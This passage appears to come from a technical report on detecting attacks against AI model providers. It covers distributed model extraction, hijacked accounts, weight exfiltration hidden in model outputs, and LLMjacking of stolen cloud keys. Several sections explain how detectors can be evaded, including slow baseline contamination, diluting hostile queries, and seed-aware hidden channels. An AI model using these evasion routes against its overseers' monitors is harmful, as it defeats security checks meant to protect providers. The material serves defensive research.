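The kernel is 1 when two embeddings are identical and approaches 0 as the distance ‖x − y‖ between them grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Liu and colleagues average the results for four bandwidths, based on the typical distance between harmless queries, so that the outcome doesn't depend on a single choice of σ.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares m queries x from the baseline with n queries y from the window:

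MMD² = [1 / m(m−1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n−1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σᵢ,ⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

This is the average similarity within the baseline, plus the average similarity within the window, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero.

Suppose two normal queries have an average similarity of 0.30, two hostile queries 0.50, and a normal and a hostile query 0.20. For an entirely hostile window, MMD² is 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.40. If only 10% of the window is hostile, the average similarity within it is 0.284 and the average similarity to the baseline is 0.29, so MMD² is 0.30 + 0.284 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.004, a hundredth of its value for the entirely hostile window.

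Liu and colleagues derived the alarm threshold from harmless traffic alone. They set aside 80% of the harmless queries as a baseline, drew 1,000 pairs of batches from it, and calculated MMD² for each pair. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these values. The detector compares each new window with 20 baseline batches and averages the results.

With a single baseline batch, this threshold gave 5.3% false alarms, close to the 5% one might expect. With five batches the rate fell to 0.3%, because averaging removes much of the chance variation while the threshold still allows for the variation of single comparisons.

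### What the June 2026 experiment found

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairs of hostile and normal query sets, drawn from four published methods of copying language models. In one pair, the hostile queries are an attacker's medical questions, and the normal queries are medical questions that real users asked ChatGPT. In another, both sets are questions from the same reading-comprehension test, but the hostile ones are wrapped in a template. In the other twelve, the hostile queries are random or natural text derived from Wikipedia, and the normal queries come from collections such as film reviews, news and yes-or-no questions.

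Each window held 1,500 queries. For comparison, Liu and colleagues adapted older detectors to the same windows and embeddings. These included PRADA and a 2021 detector, SEAT, which counts pairs of very similar queries. A third used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far each query lies from the centre of normal traffic, allowing for how widely that traffic spreads in each direction.

| Detector | False positive rate | Detected at 5% hostile | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
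|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis detector caught more of the most diluted attacks than MMD did, but with nearly fifty times as many false alarms.

Detection rates varied widely between pairs, which the averages don't show. At 5% hostile traffic, MMD caught every window with the template-wrapped questions, but only 4% of windows in two pairs where the hostile queries were natural sentences from Wikipedia and the normal ones were ordinary questions. The perfect score relied mostly on the template, which was the main difference between the hostile and normal queries. An attacker who dropped the template would remove most of what the detector had recognised.

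PRADA did even worse with its original procedure, which judges each user's stream of queries separately. It raised alarms on 51.6% of honest streams and 49.0% of hostile ones, so its alarms were useless for identifying attackers. Someone copying a language model with Wikipedia sentences doesn't change their queries in fixed steps, as the image attackers did, and the spacing of honest text queries need not follow a bell curve. SEAT's original procedure was no better, raising alarms on 14.3% of honest accounts and 15.0% of hostile ones.

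MMD's good results depend on large windows. As the theory section showed, MMD misses nearly all attacks that make up 10% of the traffic or less when each window holds only 100 queries. A key used for 200 requests a day takes more than a week to fill a window of 1,500. A provider can fill windows faster by pooling accounts, but pooling also dilutes the hostile queries. Lowering the threshold helps a little. On five pairs, moving it from the 95th percentile to the 90th raised detection at 5% hostile traffic from 74.4% to 83.6%, and false alarms from zero to 1.6%.

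Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who adapts by choosing hostile queries that look more like normal traffic. They did this for one of the fourteen pairs, in which the attacker copies a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. When 5% of queries were hostile, detection fell from 84% to 70% with one method of selection and to 78% with another, but it stayed at 100% when the share was 10% or more. The copy's accuracy fell from 76.4% to about 67% with both methods. Guessing would score about 50%, so the copy lost roughly a third of its advantage over guessing. The result is encouraging but covers a single task, and Liu and colleagues say that stronger attackers could search larger pools of queries or paraphrase them.

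### A contaminated baseline

A provider's historical traffic may already contain a copying campaign that nobody noticed. Liu and colleagues mixed hostile queries into the baseline, recalculated the threshold, and repeated the test. These results come from one of the three random repetitions, so the first row differs slightly from the averages above.

| Hostile share of the baseline | Alarms on clean windows | Alarms at 5% hostile | Alarms at 10% hostile |
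|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The pattern follows from the formula for MMD, which measures the difference between two batches and so depends on the gap between the hostile share of the window and that of the baseline. Four entries in the table have a gap of five percentage points, and their alarm rates all lie between 57% and 63%. Alarms almost disappear when the gap is zero. A clean window differs from a baseline with 5% hostile queries as much as a window with 5% hostile queries differs from a clean baseline.

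A provider would soon notice if 62.7% of its harmless windows set off alarms. A campaign that has been running steadily all along is more dangerous, because the baseline and every new window contain the same share of hostile queries and the detector raises no alarm. It would raise alarms only when the campaign grew, shrank or stopped. Entirely hostile windows still set off the alarm every time, so a provider that also examines accounts individually would catch a campaign that used only a few of them.

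Liu and colleagues recommend keeping a trusted set of older queries and controlling what enters the baseline. This conflicts with the need to keep the baseline current, since an old one makes new but harmless uses of the service look suspicious.

### How far to trust the false positive rate

The 0.3% false positive rate was measured on 2,100 harmless windows, 150 from each of 14 pairs, and the results for the separate pairs add up to six false alarms. Even if all the windows were independent, the true rate could lie between about 0.1% and 0.6%. A provider needs a rate of roughly 1 in 10,000 when one account in 10,000 is illicit. At that rate, one would expect 0.2 false alarms in this test instead of six.

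The windows aren't all independent, either. Eight of the pairs use only four sets of normal text, each matched with two kinds of attack, and the two pairs that share a set have identical false positive rates. It seems that the same harmless windows count twice, which would leave about 1,500 distinct ones. Each window is also drawn at random from the same held-out fifth of its collection, so different windows can contain the same queries.

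A larger problem is that each normal set is much narrower than the traffic of a real API. When a baseline of film reviews is tested on more reviews from the same collection, the test leaves out the changes in traffic caused by school holidays, product launches and customers with unusual work. Random splitting also makes the baseline and the harmless windows as similar as possible. The experiment therefore measures how well MMD separates two known kinds of text, but gives little evidence of how often a provider's ordinary traffic would trigger a false alarm.

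### The same test on real chat traffic

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tried a version of the MMD test on WildChat, a public log of real conversations with ChatGPT. The log has no account names, so the paper treated each scrambled network address as an account. In each simulated campaign, 50 hostile accounts replaced honest ones. Each was about as active as a typical user, and together they sent about 1,640 queries a week.

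Khilar set the threshold from earlier weeks, as a provider would have to, and aimed for false alarms in 1% of harmless weeks, but the MMD test raised them in 11.6%. It caught 60% of campaigns that used generated maths problems, 32% of those that used programming tasks, and 1% of those with a broad mix of instructions. Detectors that judged each account separately caught at most 1% of any campaign. With its threshold reset to give exactly 1% false alarms, the MMD test still caught 58% of maths campaigns. But a provider could not choose that threshold in advance, because it depends on future harmless traffic.

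The gap between 0.3% and 11.6% arises at least partly because normal traffic drifts from week to week. For the same reason, Khilar counts weeks rather than windows as independent evidence. One detector in the study raised no false alarm in 960 windows, which would put its false positive rate below 0.3% if the windows were independent. But the windows came from only 24 weeks, and 24 weeks without a false alarm only put the rate below about 12%.

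Khilar's own detectors look for groups of accounts that deviate from normal traffic together. The most robust one, hollowed selection, works like this:

1. It summarises the subjects of each account's queries and subtracts what was normal over the previous four weeks.
2. It scales every account's deviation to the same length, so that only its direction counts, and removes any shift common to all accounts.
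3. It compares every pair of accounts and finds the group whose deviations point most nearly the same way.
4. It scores how concentrated that group's subjects are, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds almost all the scores from past weeks.

Scaling in the second step makes it harder to evade detection by adding harmless queries. If half of an account's queries are harmless, its deviation is smaller but still points towards the same subject.

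Khilar developed the method on one part of the log, then tested it unchanged on 17 later weeks. Hollowed selection raised false alarms in 1.9% of harmless windows, about twice the target. It caught every maths campaign and 50% to 57% of campaigns in which half the queries were ordinary. However, hostile accounts made up a large part of these windows. In other tests, where they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector with both a low false positive rate and good detection. The share of hostile accounts at a real provider would probably be far smaller still.

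Hollowed selection also raised a false alarm every time in a test where ten accounts ran a standard set of school maths problems, as a customer might when comparing models. The method detects when accounts change subject together but can't identify the reason.

Slow contamination was the most serious threat Khilar found. When hostile traffic grew gradually during the weeks used for calibration, detection by hollowed selection fell from 98% to 32%, and detection by another detector fell from 80% to 2%. Once contaminated windows make up more than 1% of the history, they can determine a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms. Khilar advises providers to keep a frozen copy of the baseline alongside the current one and check whether the threshold drifts.

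Khilar also measured what an undetected copier would gain, by training a small language model on the answers from each campaign. With 3,000 queries, an easily detected maths campaign raised the model's score on school maths problems by 10.4 percentage points. The best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points. This supports the finding by Liu and colleagues that avoiding detection lowers the quality of the copy, but only for skills the copying model lacks. Another small model already had the mathematical ability and needed only to learn the expected answer format. It gained 9.8 points from 100 queries, and ordinary-looking queries worked just as well.

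A reseller that passes on the requests of real customers and keeps the answers could hide its copying with little effort. Its queries may have the same statistics as honest traffic, because honest people wrote them. Khilar did not simulate this case, although such resellers appear among the real copying campaigns described later.

Khilar's percentages would not apply directly to a commercial API, because WildChat is consumer chat and several people can appear under one network address. They are still better evidence about false alarms than the June experiment, since the harmless traffic came from real users over many months.

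### Timing instead of content

Accounts that send different queries may still share software. Anyone who runs a copying campaign through many accounts needs a program to choose which account sends the next request, and its choices leave a pattern. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) used only two timestamps for each request, when it arrived and when the answer finished.

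Suppose eight copies of a program share 40 accounts, and each copy waits for one answer before sending its next request. At most eight accounts are busy at any moment, and as soon as one becomes idle another becomes busy. Khilar measures this with an occupancy ratio:

R = variance of the total number of requests in progress / sum of the variances for the separate accounts

Independent accounts give an R of about 1. In the example, each account is busy a fifth of the time, so its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the variances of the 40 accounts add up to 6.4. If the accounts were independent, the number busy at once would vary around eight with a standard deviation of about 2.5. With the shared program, that number stays almost exactly at eight, so R is close to zero.

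The method works best when the provider already knows some of the accounts. Given a fifth of a group's accounts, it ranked the rest within 20 minutes with an AUC of 0.92 to 1.00 for several kinds of sharing program. AUC is the probability that a random member of the group ranks above a random outsider. The tests included a live system with 742 keys and records from a commercial service with up to 3,069 accounts. A search of the commercial records for a hidden group failed when no accounts were known in advance, and some ways of assigning accounts leave no timing pattern.

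One group the method recovered was a simulated company spreading ordinary work over its own keys, so timing can link accounts but not show that they are hostile. The first few hostile accounts have to be identified from another source, such as payment records or a content detector. Khilar cites a provider that puts the false positive rate of its classifiers below 0.1%. That is better than the June result, but if one account in 10,000 is illicit, it could still produce about ten false alarms for every true one.

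### Single sessions and agent tasks

A provider may not want to wait for 1,500 queries or a week of traffic. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, give each session a suspicion score that combines three signals, including suspicious keywords and session length, and activate a trap when the score reaches an alarm level. With the level set at 0.5, they report false triggers in 1.3% of simulated harmless sessions on medical subjects. At 0.6, they report none among several profiles of demanding users, but one profile came close. It was a student asking for rapid definitions before an exam, and 5% of its scores were above 0.57. The 500 sessions in the main test had only 50 queries each, which kept the part of the score that grows with session length at 0.07 or below. Session length alone would bring an honest customer with ten times as many queries much closer to the alarm level.

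Most of these experiments assume that the attacker wants the model's knowledge or its answers to short questions. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), which describes a simulator of attacks on model services, distinguishes this from copying the behaviour of an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools. An attacker who wants knowledge works through a subject piece by piece, so the queries gradually cover it. To copy an agent, the attacker instead sets elaborate tasks and records the chain of actions, which the simulator represents as long sequences of tool use with very little variety in the queries.

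These patterns are assumptions built into the simulator, and nobody has yet checked them against recorded attacks. If they are right, the number and order of tool calls would be more useful to a detector than the range of subjects. Liu and colleagues say they have not tested queries that use tools.

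## Experiments: spotting hijacked accounts, compromised servers and stolen weights

A thief who copies a model with an engineer's login may never query it, so tests of query traffic would miss the theft. Other experiments try to detect intruders from how an account is used, how programs on a server behave, or what data leaves the server.

### Learning a user's habits

Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, recorded 15,000 commands typed by each of about 70 users of the Unix operating system. They chose 50 users as victims and the other 20 as impostors. Each victim's first 5,000 commands served as the baseline. They divided the remaining commands into test blocks of 100 and inserted some blocks from impostors, without telling the analysts where. Just under 5% of the test blocks came from impostors.

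The simplest of the six detectors gave a block a high score if it contained commands that were new to the account, especially ones that few other people used. This works because almost half of the commands in the baseline data were used by only one person. The detector missed 60.6% of the impostors' blocks, with a false positive rate of 1.4%. A detector based on the order of commands missed only 30.7%, but its false positive rate was 6.7%. Four of the six detectors had a target false positive rate of 1%, and none met it.

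Maxion and Townsend (2002), in *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*, raised the true positive rate to 61.5% at a false positive rate of 1.3%. They used a naive Bayes classifier, a method for sorting documents by subject, which estimates the probability that user u types command c:

P(c | u) = (times u typed c + 0.01) / (total commands by u + 0.01 × number of distinct commands)

The 0.01 keeps a new command from having a probability of zero. The classifier multiplies the probabilities of all 100 commands in a block, repeats the calculation using the habits of the other 49 users, and raises an alarm if the first result is too small relative to the second. These rates give a precision of about 70% on the test blocks, but precision would fall below 0.5% if only one block in 10,000 came from an impostor.

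Maxion and Townsend also tested every user as an impostor on every other user's account. The easiest accounts to impersonate belonged to people with average habits. One user relied almost entirely on three commands, and no impostor escaped detection on that account. Four users caused 60% of the false alarms, and most arose because users' habits had changed since the baseline. This suggests that a key used for one automated job is easier to protect than the account of a researcher who tries something new every week.

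The impostors' commands came from ordinary work, so none of them was stealing anything. Schonlau and colleagues considered this a worst case for detection, because a real intruder would probably behave more unusually. Maxion and Townsend objected that the impostors did not realistically represent an intruder, and that nobody knew what a real one looked like.

### Insiders in an invented company

Companies rarely release records of insider theft, so many researchers use the synthetic CERT data from Carnegie Mellon University. *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013) describes the simulator behind such data, which gives each invented employee friends, interests, a personality and a level of job satisfaction, and then generates records of their activity. In one scenario, an employee angered by layoffs becomes less punctual and uploads company documents to Dropbox.

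Release r4.2 of the CERT data covers 1,000 employees and 32.8 million activities. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), 70 employees carry out 7,316 hostile activities, or about one in 4,500 of the total.

Some of the best recent results on these data come from Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MV-Gate*. Their detector reads the sequence of a user's actions along with two statistics for each action. One shows whether the action is new or rare for that user. The other compares its recent frequency with its long-term frequency:

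f = (recent rate − long-term rate) / long-term rate

If an employee copies files to a USB drive three times in the last three days and ten times in the last thirty, the recent rate is 1 a day and the long-term rate is 0.33 a day, so f is 2. On r4.2, the detector found 92.7% of hostile sessions with a precision of 98.5%, compared with 80.5% of sessions without the two statistics. On the larger release r5.2, it found 93.4% with a precision of 99.1%.

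These precision figures depend on an unusually high base rate. The published results for r4.2 imply that about 14% of the test sessions were hostile, presumably because Kong and colleagues used only employees labelled as insiders in one scenario. With the implied false positive rate of roughly 0.2%, precision would fall to about 30% if one session in 1,000 were hostile. The detector also learned from labelled examples of the attack, and few companies have such examples. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) uses a more realistic design and trains only on harmless behaviour.

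A test with a lower base rate gave weaker results. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) used 76,622 daily records from the CERT data, 966 of them hostile. Its detector identified 81.4% of the insiders, with a precision of 57.6%. The detector classified people rather than sessions, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

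### How far to trust synthetic employees

Glasser and Lindauer warned against reading too much into their synthetic data. Such data can confirm that a detector finds the 0.1% of employees who use USB drives most, but not that these employees are more likely to be thieves, because the simulator's designers decided how thieves behave. A high score therefore shows only that a detector finds the behaviour the designers assigned to insiders.

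The background activity in the CERT data is also simplified. Early versions lacked patterns that researchers consistently find in real social networks. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) points out that the data contain no chat threads or descriptions of code changes, which would make up much of the record at an AI company.

The simulated thieves in the CERT data don't adapt to being watched, either. *HBEE* (2026) simulated an insider controlled by a language model that was told to avoid attention. Colleagues were less suspicious of this insider than of a random innocent employee, while scores based on individual behaviour did not change. This is a reason not to rely on colleagues' reports alone, but nobody has calibrated the simulation against a real organisation.

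In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues inserted fictional attacks into records of real users. This makes the measured false positive rates much more credible, but the true positive rates still depend on the fictional attacks.

### Learning the boundary of normal server behaviour

Programs on a server often run in containers, which package a program with everything it needs and isolate it from other programs. A program in a container still relies on the operating system to open files, start processes and send data, and each request it makes for these is a system call. *A real-time intrusion detection system based on OC-SVM for containerized applications* (Zhang, Cushing and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that uses these calls to detect attacks. The system was built at the University of Amsterdam for organisations that pool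 data, for example to train a model together.

The system divides the stream of calls into segments of 30,000 and calculates the share of each type of call. If 12,000 of the calls in a segment read from a file, the share for reading is 0.4. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to rare calls, which worked much worse, and counting sequences of three calls, which worked about as well but took longer.

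A one-class support vector machine then learns what is normal from harmless segments alone. It treats each segment as a point and looks for the smallest sphere that contains most of them:

minimise R² + C × Σ ξᵢ

subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here a is the centre of the sphere, R is its radius, and xᵢ holds the values for one training segment. The slack ξᵢ allows that segment to lie outside the sphere, and the constant C sets the penalty for this. A high C enlarges the sphere to include unusual segments, so the detector may miss more attacks, while a low C gives a tighter sphere and more false alarms.

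Normal segments rarely form a neat ball, so the function Φ first maps them into a space with many more dimensions. The algorithm can skip calculating the map because it needs only the similarity between pairs of mapped segments, which it gets from a kernel such as the Gaussian one in the MMD test for query traffic. In the original space, the sphere corresponds to an irregular boundary that can surround several separate groups, such as the loading and calculating phases of a training job. A new segment sets off the alarm if it falls outside this boundary.

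Zhang and colleagues ran tests on two databases with simulated users and on a program that trains an image classifier. The attacks on the classifier used eight methods to produce adversarial images, which look ordinary to people but mislead the model.

| Program | Attack | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CouchDB database | Breaking out of the container and running other code | 100% | 6.7% |
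| MongoDB database | Guessing passwords by brute force | 100% | 2.0% |
| Classifier training | Adversarial images, four methods | 100% | 12% |
| Classifier training | Adversarial images, three methods | 96% to 99% | 12% |
| Classifier training | Adversarial images, TPGD method | 55% | 12% |

The paper's formula for the false positive rate gives the share of alarms that are false. That share would vary with the number of hostile segments, but the rate is 12% for all eight methods, so Zhang and colleagues probably calculated the usual false positive rate instead.

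The classifier's results rest on very little data. The recording lengths imply about 94 normal segments but only three for the TPGD attack. The hostile recordings contain only the calls made while the attack code was running. In a real attack, ordinary training calls could fill much of the same segment and make it harder to distinguish from a normal one.

Even a 2% false positive rate is a burden on a busy server, because one that fills a segment every minute would produce about 29 false alarms a day. Zhang and colleagues therefore give low priority to an anomaly whose neighbouring segments are normal, unless it matches a known attack. In a test on MongoDB, ignoring these isolated anomalies cut the false positive rate from 1.3–2.1% to at most 1.4%, and to zero at the best segment length. The detector still caught every hostile segment. However, this approach could hide a new attack that finishes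 within one segment.

The baseline starts out clean because experts inspect the program and record its calls in a secure environment. Later, the system retrains on new calls if their alarm rate stays close to the original false positive rate. A slow intruder who triggers only a few extra alarms might pass this check, and the system would then add the intruder's calls to the baseline.

### Weights in network traffic

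*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) counts the size of model weights among the defender's main advantages. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 60 GB, as much as 30 million answers of 2 KB. A flow record would show 60 GB going to an unfamiliar address even if the thief encrypted the data. Sending the weights in small portions over several months would be less conspicuous, and detecting it would call for a cumulative test such as CUSUM.

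Experiments on encrypted traffic can easily give misleading results. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026) studied how to recognise the connections through which attackers control malware. When the researchers deliberately let information from the test data influence how the training data was prepared, the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, changed by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. More than half of the connections were hostile, and the harmless ones came from the same isolated test machines rather than a working company. The study concerns malware, but a test of weight theft could have the same flaws.

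### Recomputing an answer

An intruder who controls a model's server could also hide the weights in the model's answers, which the server has to send to customers anyway. Rinberg and colleagues detect this by recomputing the answers on a second, trusted server.

A language model calculates a score for every token it could produce next, and the server picks one partly at random. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that the provider can record. A second server with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens, but it doesn't always. Graphics chips may add numbers in a different order each time, and because computers round the results, the scores can differ slightly. This can reverse the ranking of two tokens whose scores are nearly equal.

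The procedure works as follows:

1. A separate server records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. The trusted server takes a random sample of these records and runs each prompt and answer through the model in a single pass, which is cheaper than writing the answer again.
3. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest server with that seed would have been to pick it, allowing for rounding.
4. A token is "safe" if this likelihood is high enough. Otherwise it is "suspicious" if the model gave it one of the highest scores, and "dangerous" if not.

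This limits how much data an answer can hide. If the check would accept only one token at some position, the intruder has no choice there and can convey nothing. With two acceptable tokens, the choice can convey one bit, and with eight it can convey three. In general:

hidden bits ≤ Σ log₂(number of acceptable tokens at each position)

Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding left the next token undetermined at only about 2% of positions. With two acceptable tokens at each of these positions, 100 tokens could hide at most two bits, however the intruder encoded the data. A server that could send any of 150,000 tokens could convey about 17 bits with each one. A suspicious token counts as a choice among the top-ranked tokens, and a dangerous one as a choice from the whole vocabulary.

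On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the amount of data an attacker could hide in answers to less than 0.5%, with a false positive rate below 0.01%. Theft would take over 200 times as long, so a two-day theft would take more than a year.

The provider can check a random sample of answers instead of every one. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, however many answers the service sends. The method assumes the intruder cannot predict the sample, alter the records, influence the seeds or send data out by another route.

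The false positive rate applies to single tokens. At 0.01%, an honest answer of 500 tokens has almost a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. Rinberg and colleagues left open how a provider should combine the results for many tokens.

### Combining evidence from many answers

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) addresses that problem. In its tests, between 41% and 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, contained at least one mismatched token, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of exfiltration. The detector therefore also uses the margin, which is how far the correct token was ahead of the next one. Rounding can easily explain a mismatch when the margin is narrow, but rarely when it is wide.

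For each of seven minimum margins, the detector records whether an answer contains a mismatch at least that wide. From 125 trusted answers, it calculates a cautious upper limit q for how often this happens in honest traffic. It then keeps a running measure of evidence, which starts at 1 and which each answer multiplies by

1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 otherwise. The detector sets the stake λ using only earlier answers. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, an answer with a wide mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. If 10% of honest answers have such a mismatch, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so honest traffic doesn't increase the evidence on average. If an attack raises that share to 50%, each pair of answers typically multiplies the evidence by 5.5 × 0.5 = 2.75, and it reaches 200 after about 11 answers.

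The alarm goes off when the average evidence for the seven margins reaches 200. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever turning one dollar into 200, and the same rule, called Ville's inequality, applies here. Adding 0.5% for the chance that the limits are too low, we get a probability of at most 1% of ever raising a false alarm. CUSUM gives no such guarantee, because it will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough.

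Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 sequences of 250 answers each. When the attacker didn't know the seed, the detector caught the attack in every sequence, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A comparison rule that raised an alarm at the first dangerous token missed all of these attacks and raised false alarms on at least 98% of honest sequences.

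An attacker who knows the seed can imitate harmless mismatches more closely. On Qwen3-32B, the detector still caught every attack that hid 0.026 bits per token or more. It caught almost none on two models that use only part of their network for each token, because answers these models generated without an attack already contained many mismatches with wide margins.

One of the undetected attacks hid 0.03 bits per token in the answers of a model with 30 billion parameters. At that rate, copying all 60 GB of weights would take about 16 trillion tokens. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day, at four bytes per token, would take about two months to send that many. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 17 answers of 500 tokens. The detection method can therefore slow the theft of a whole model considerably, but it offers little protection for small secrets.

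The 1% guarantee holds only if the prompts, model and hardware stay the same as during calibration. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues drew all the test sequences for each model from the same 250 prompts and ran one request at a time. On a busy server, the number of simultaneous requests changes the rounding, which Rinberg and colleagues call the most common source of numerical noise. A provider would have to calibrate the detector under real load, and more harmless mismatches would probably make attacks harder to detect.

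### What each sensor misses

| Sensor | What it detects best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Account habits | An impostor who works differently from the owner | An impostor with average habits, an insider whose theft resembles normal work, an account that was hostile from the start |
| System calls | Unfamiliar programs and unusual activity on a server | Use of a stolen key, theft that needs only the usual calls |
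| Network flows | A large transfer to an unfamiliar address | Slow transfers, data hidden in ordinary answers |
| Recomputed answers | Answers that the server has altered | Small secrets, weights that leave by another route, copying a model by querying it |

Recomputing a server's answers doesn't reveal model extraction through the public interface, because the server answers those queries normally and the recomputed tokens match the originals. They also match if a thief exports the weights with an engineer's stolen login. That theft is more likely to show up in the account's activity or the network flows.

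The sensors also differ in how easily an intruder can tamper with them. Someone who controls a server may be able to falsify its system-call records. Flow records from separate network equipment and checks run on a separate trusted server are safer, unless the intruder has broken into those machines too.

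## What decoys and cloud logs show about stolen model access

In the experiments above, researchers chose the hostile behaviour, and real intruders may act differently. To observe real intruders, security teams set up honeypots, which are decoy systems or keys that record everyone who uses them. They also study cloud logs and telemetry from systems that intruders have broken into.

### Why a decoy needs no baseline

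As the theory section showed, most alarms are false when illicit accounts are rare. A honeypot changes the base rate. Every use of the decoy raises an alarm, so the true and false positive rates are both 100% and the formula for precision reduces to the base rate b:

precision = (b × 1) / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × 1) = b

For a key that exists only as bait, b is the share of uses that are hostile. It should be close to 1, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use such a key. Even if one use in ten were harmless, 90% of alarms would still be true.

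The base rate is lower for a decoy server that anyone on the internet can reach. Research scanners such as Shodan and Censys, which catalogue machines on the internet, also contact such servers (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026, *OllamaDrama*). Some users may not know they are using someone else's machine. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarises a case in which someone offered a decoy to others as a "free" language model. The decoy then received a genuine programming session, including the user's working directories and session history.

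A decoy must also be convincing. Elzer and colleagues, at the Technical University of Denmark, built theirs to imitate Ollama, a program that runs language models on a user's own server and requires no password by default. The decoy has no model behind it, but it sends correctly formatted replies after realistic delays, including more than 50 seconds when a caller requests a model that a real server would first have to load. A more elaborate version remembers each caller for 30 minutes and can do simple arithmetic, because many callers use it as a test.

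Some callers seem to test for decoys. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes servers where the most common test question was a riddle about a farmer's sheep. The numbers changed every time, so a decoy's stored answer would be wrong. Attackers who recognise a decoy can leave, and its records then contain little about what they would have done on a real server.

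Decoys also have no normal customers, so their operators can describe what intruders do but cannot measure how often honest customers do the same. Because these decoys attract people looking for open servers and leaked keys, they provide almost no evidence about insiders or false accounts at a commercial provider.

### The discovery of LLMjacking

Sysdig reported the first known LLMjacking attack in May 2024. Intruders exploited an old flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, to steal cloud credentials from a server. They then tried to use Anthropic's Claude models through the owner's account.

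Sysdig traced the requests to a script that tested stolen credentials on ten services, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure, Google's Vertex AI and the voice generator ElevenLabs. The malformed request described in the first section was one of the script's tests. The intruders also checked whether Bedrock was recording the account's prompts and answers.

Sysdig found signs of a program called OAI Reverse Proxy, which lets many people use a pool of keys without seeing the keys. That suggested the intruders meant to sell access. The proxy's developers state that it will not use an AWS key with prompt logging switched on. Reselling also complicates detection, because a single stolen key may carry requests from many unrelated people, who have no common habits for a detector to learn.

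Sysdig estimated what such a theft could cost the victim if the thief used the full quota for Claude 2 in four regions:

500,000 tokens a minute × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens = $8 a minute

$8 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

The price is the average of the charges for input and output tokens. The result is a worst-case estimate that assumes the thief uses 2.88 billion tokens a day without a pause. A thief who uses up the quota also prevents the owner from using the models.

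### From testing keys to changing the account

Thieves had become bolder by September 2024. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes more than 85,000 Bedrock requests over several months. About 61,000 came within three hours on 11 July, or between five and six a second, and another 15,000 came on 24 July. Those two bursts make up almost 90% of the total, so the tenfold increase Sysdig reported for July probably doesn't reflect steady growth. On the remaining days the thieves made only hundreds of requests, which could easily go unnoticed in a busy account.

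Sysdig raised its worst-case cost to more than $100,000 a day for newer models such as Claude 3 Opus. If each request in the July burst used 2,000 tokens at the Claude 2 price, the burst would have cost about $1,950, roughly a third of Sysdig's earlier worst case for three hours. The token count is an assumption, but the result suggests that thieves can approach the worst case for a few hours. There is much less evidence that they can do so for days.

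Earlier intruders used only models that the victim had already enabled, but some later ones enabled new models themselves. Some also deleted the setting that records prompts and answers, which earlier intruders had only checked. This hides their prompts, but CloudTrail still records the deletion and every later request. Sysdig could read prompts only from thieves who had not checked for logging, so its finding that about 95% of prompts were role-play describes only the less careful thieves.

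Thieves also began using Converse, a new way of sending requests to Bedrock, within 30 days of its release. Sysdig's rule for malformed requests matches the older call, InvokeModel, but CloudTrail records Converse requests under a different name. A signature can therefore stop working because the provider changes its service, even if the attackers' methods stay the same.

### Open servers and resale

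Many later attackers did not need a stolen key. According to Sysdig, researchers have counted about 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet. Attackers can find them in public catalogues that security researchers also use.

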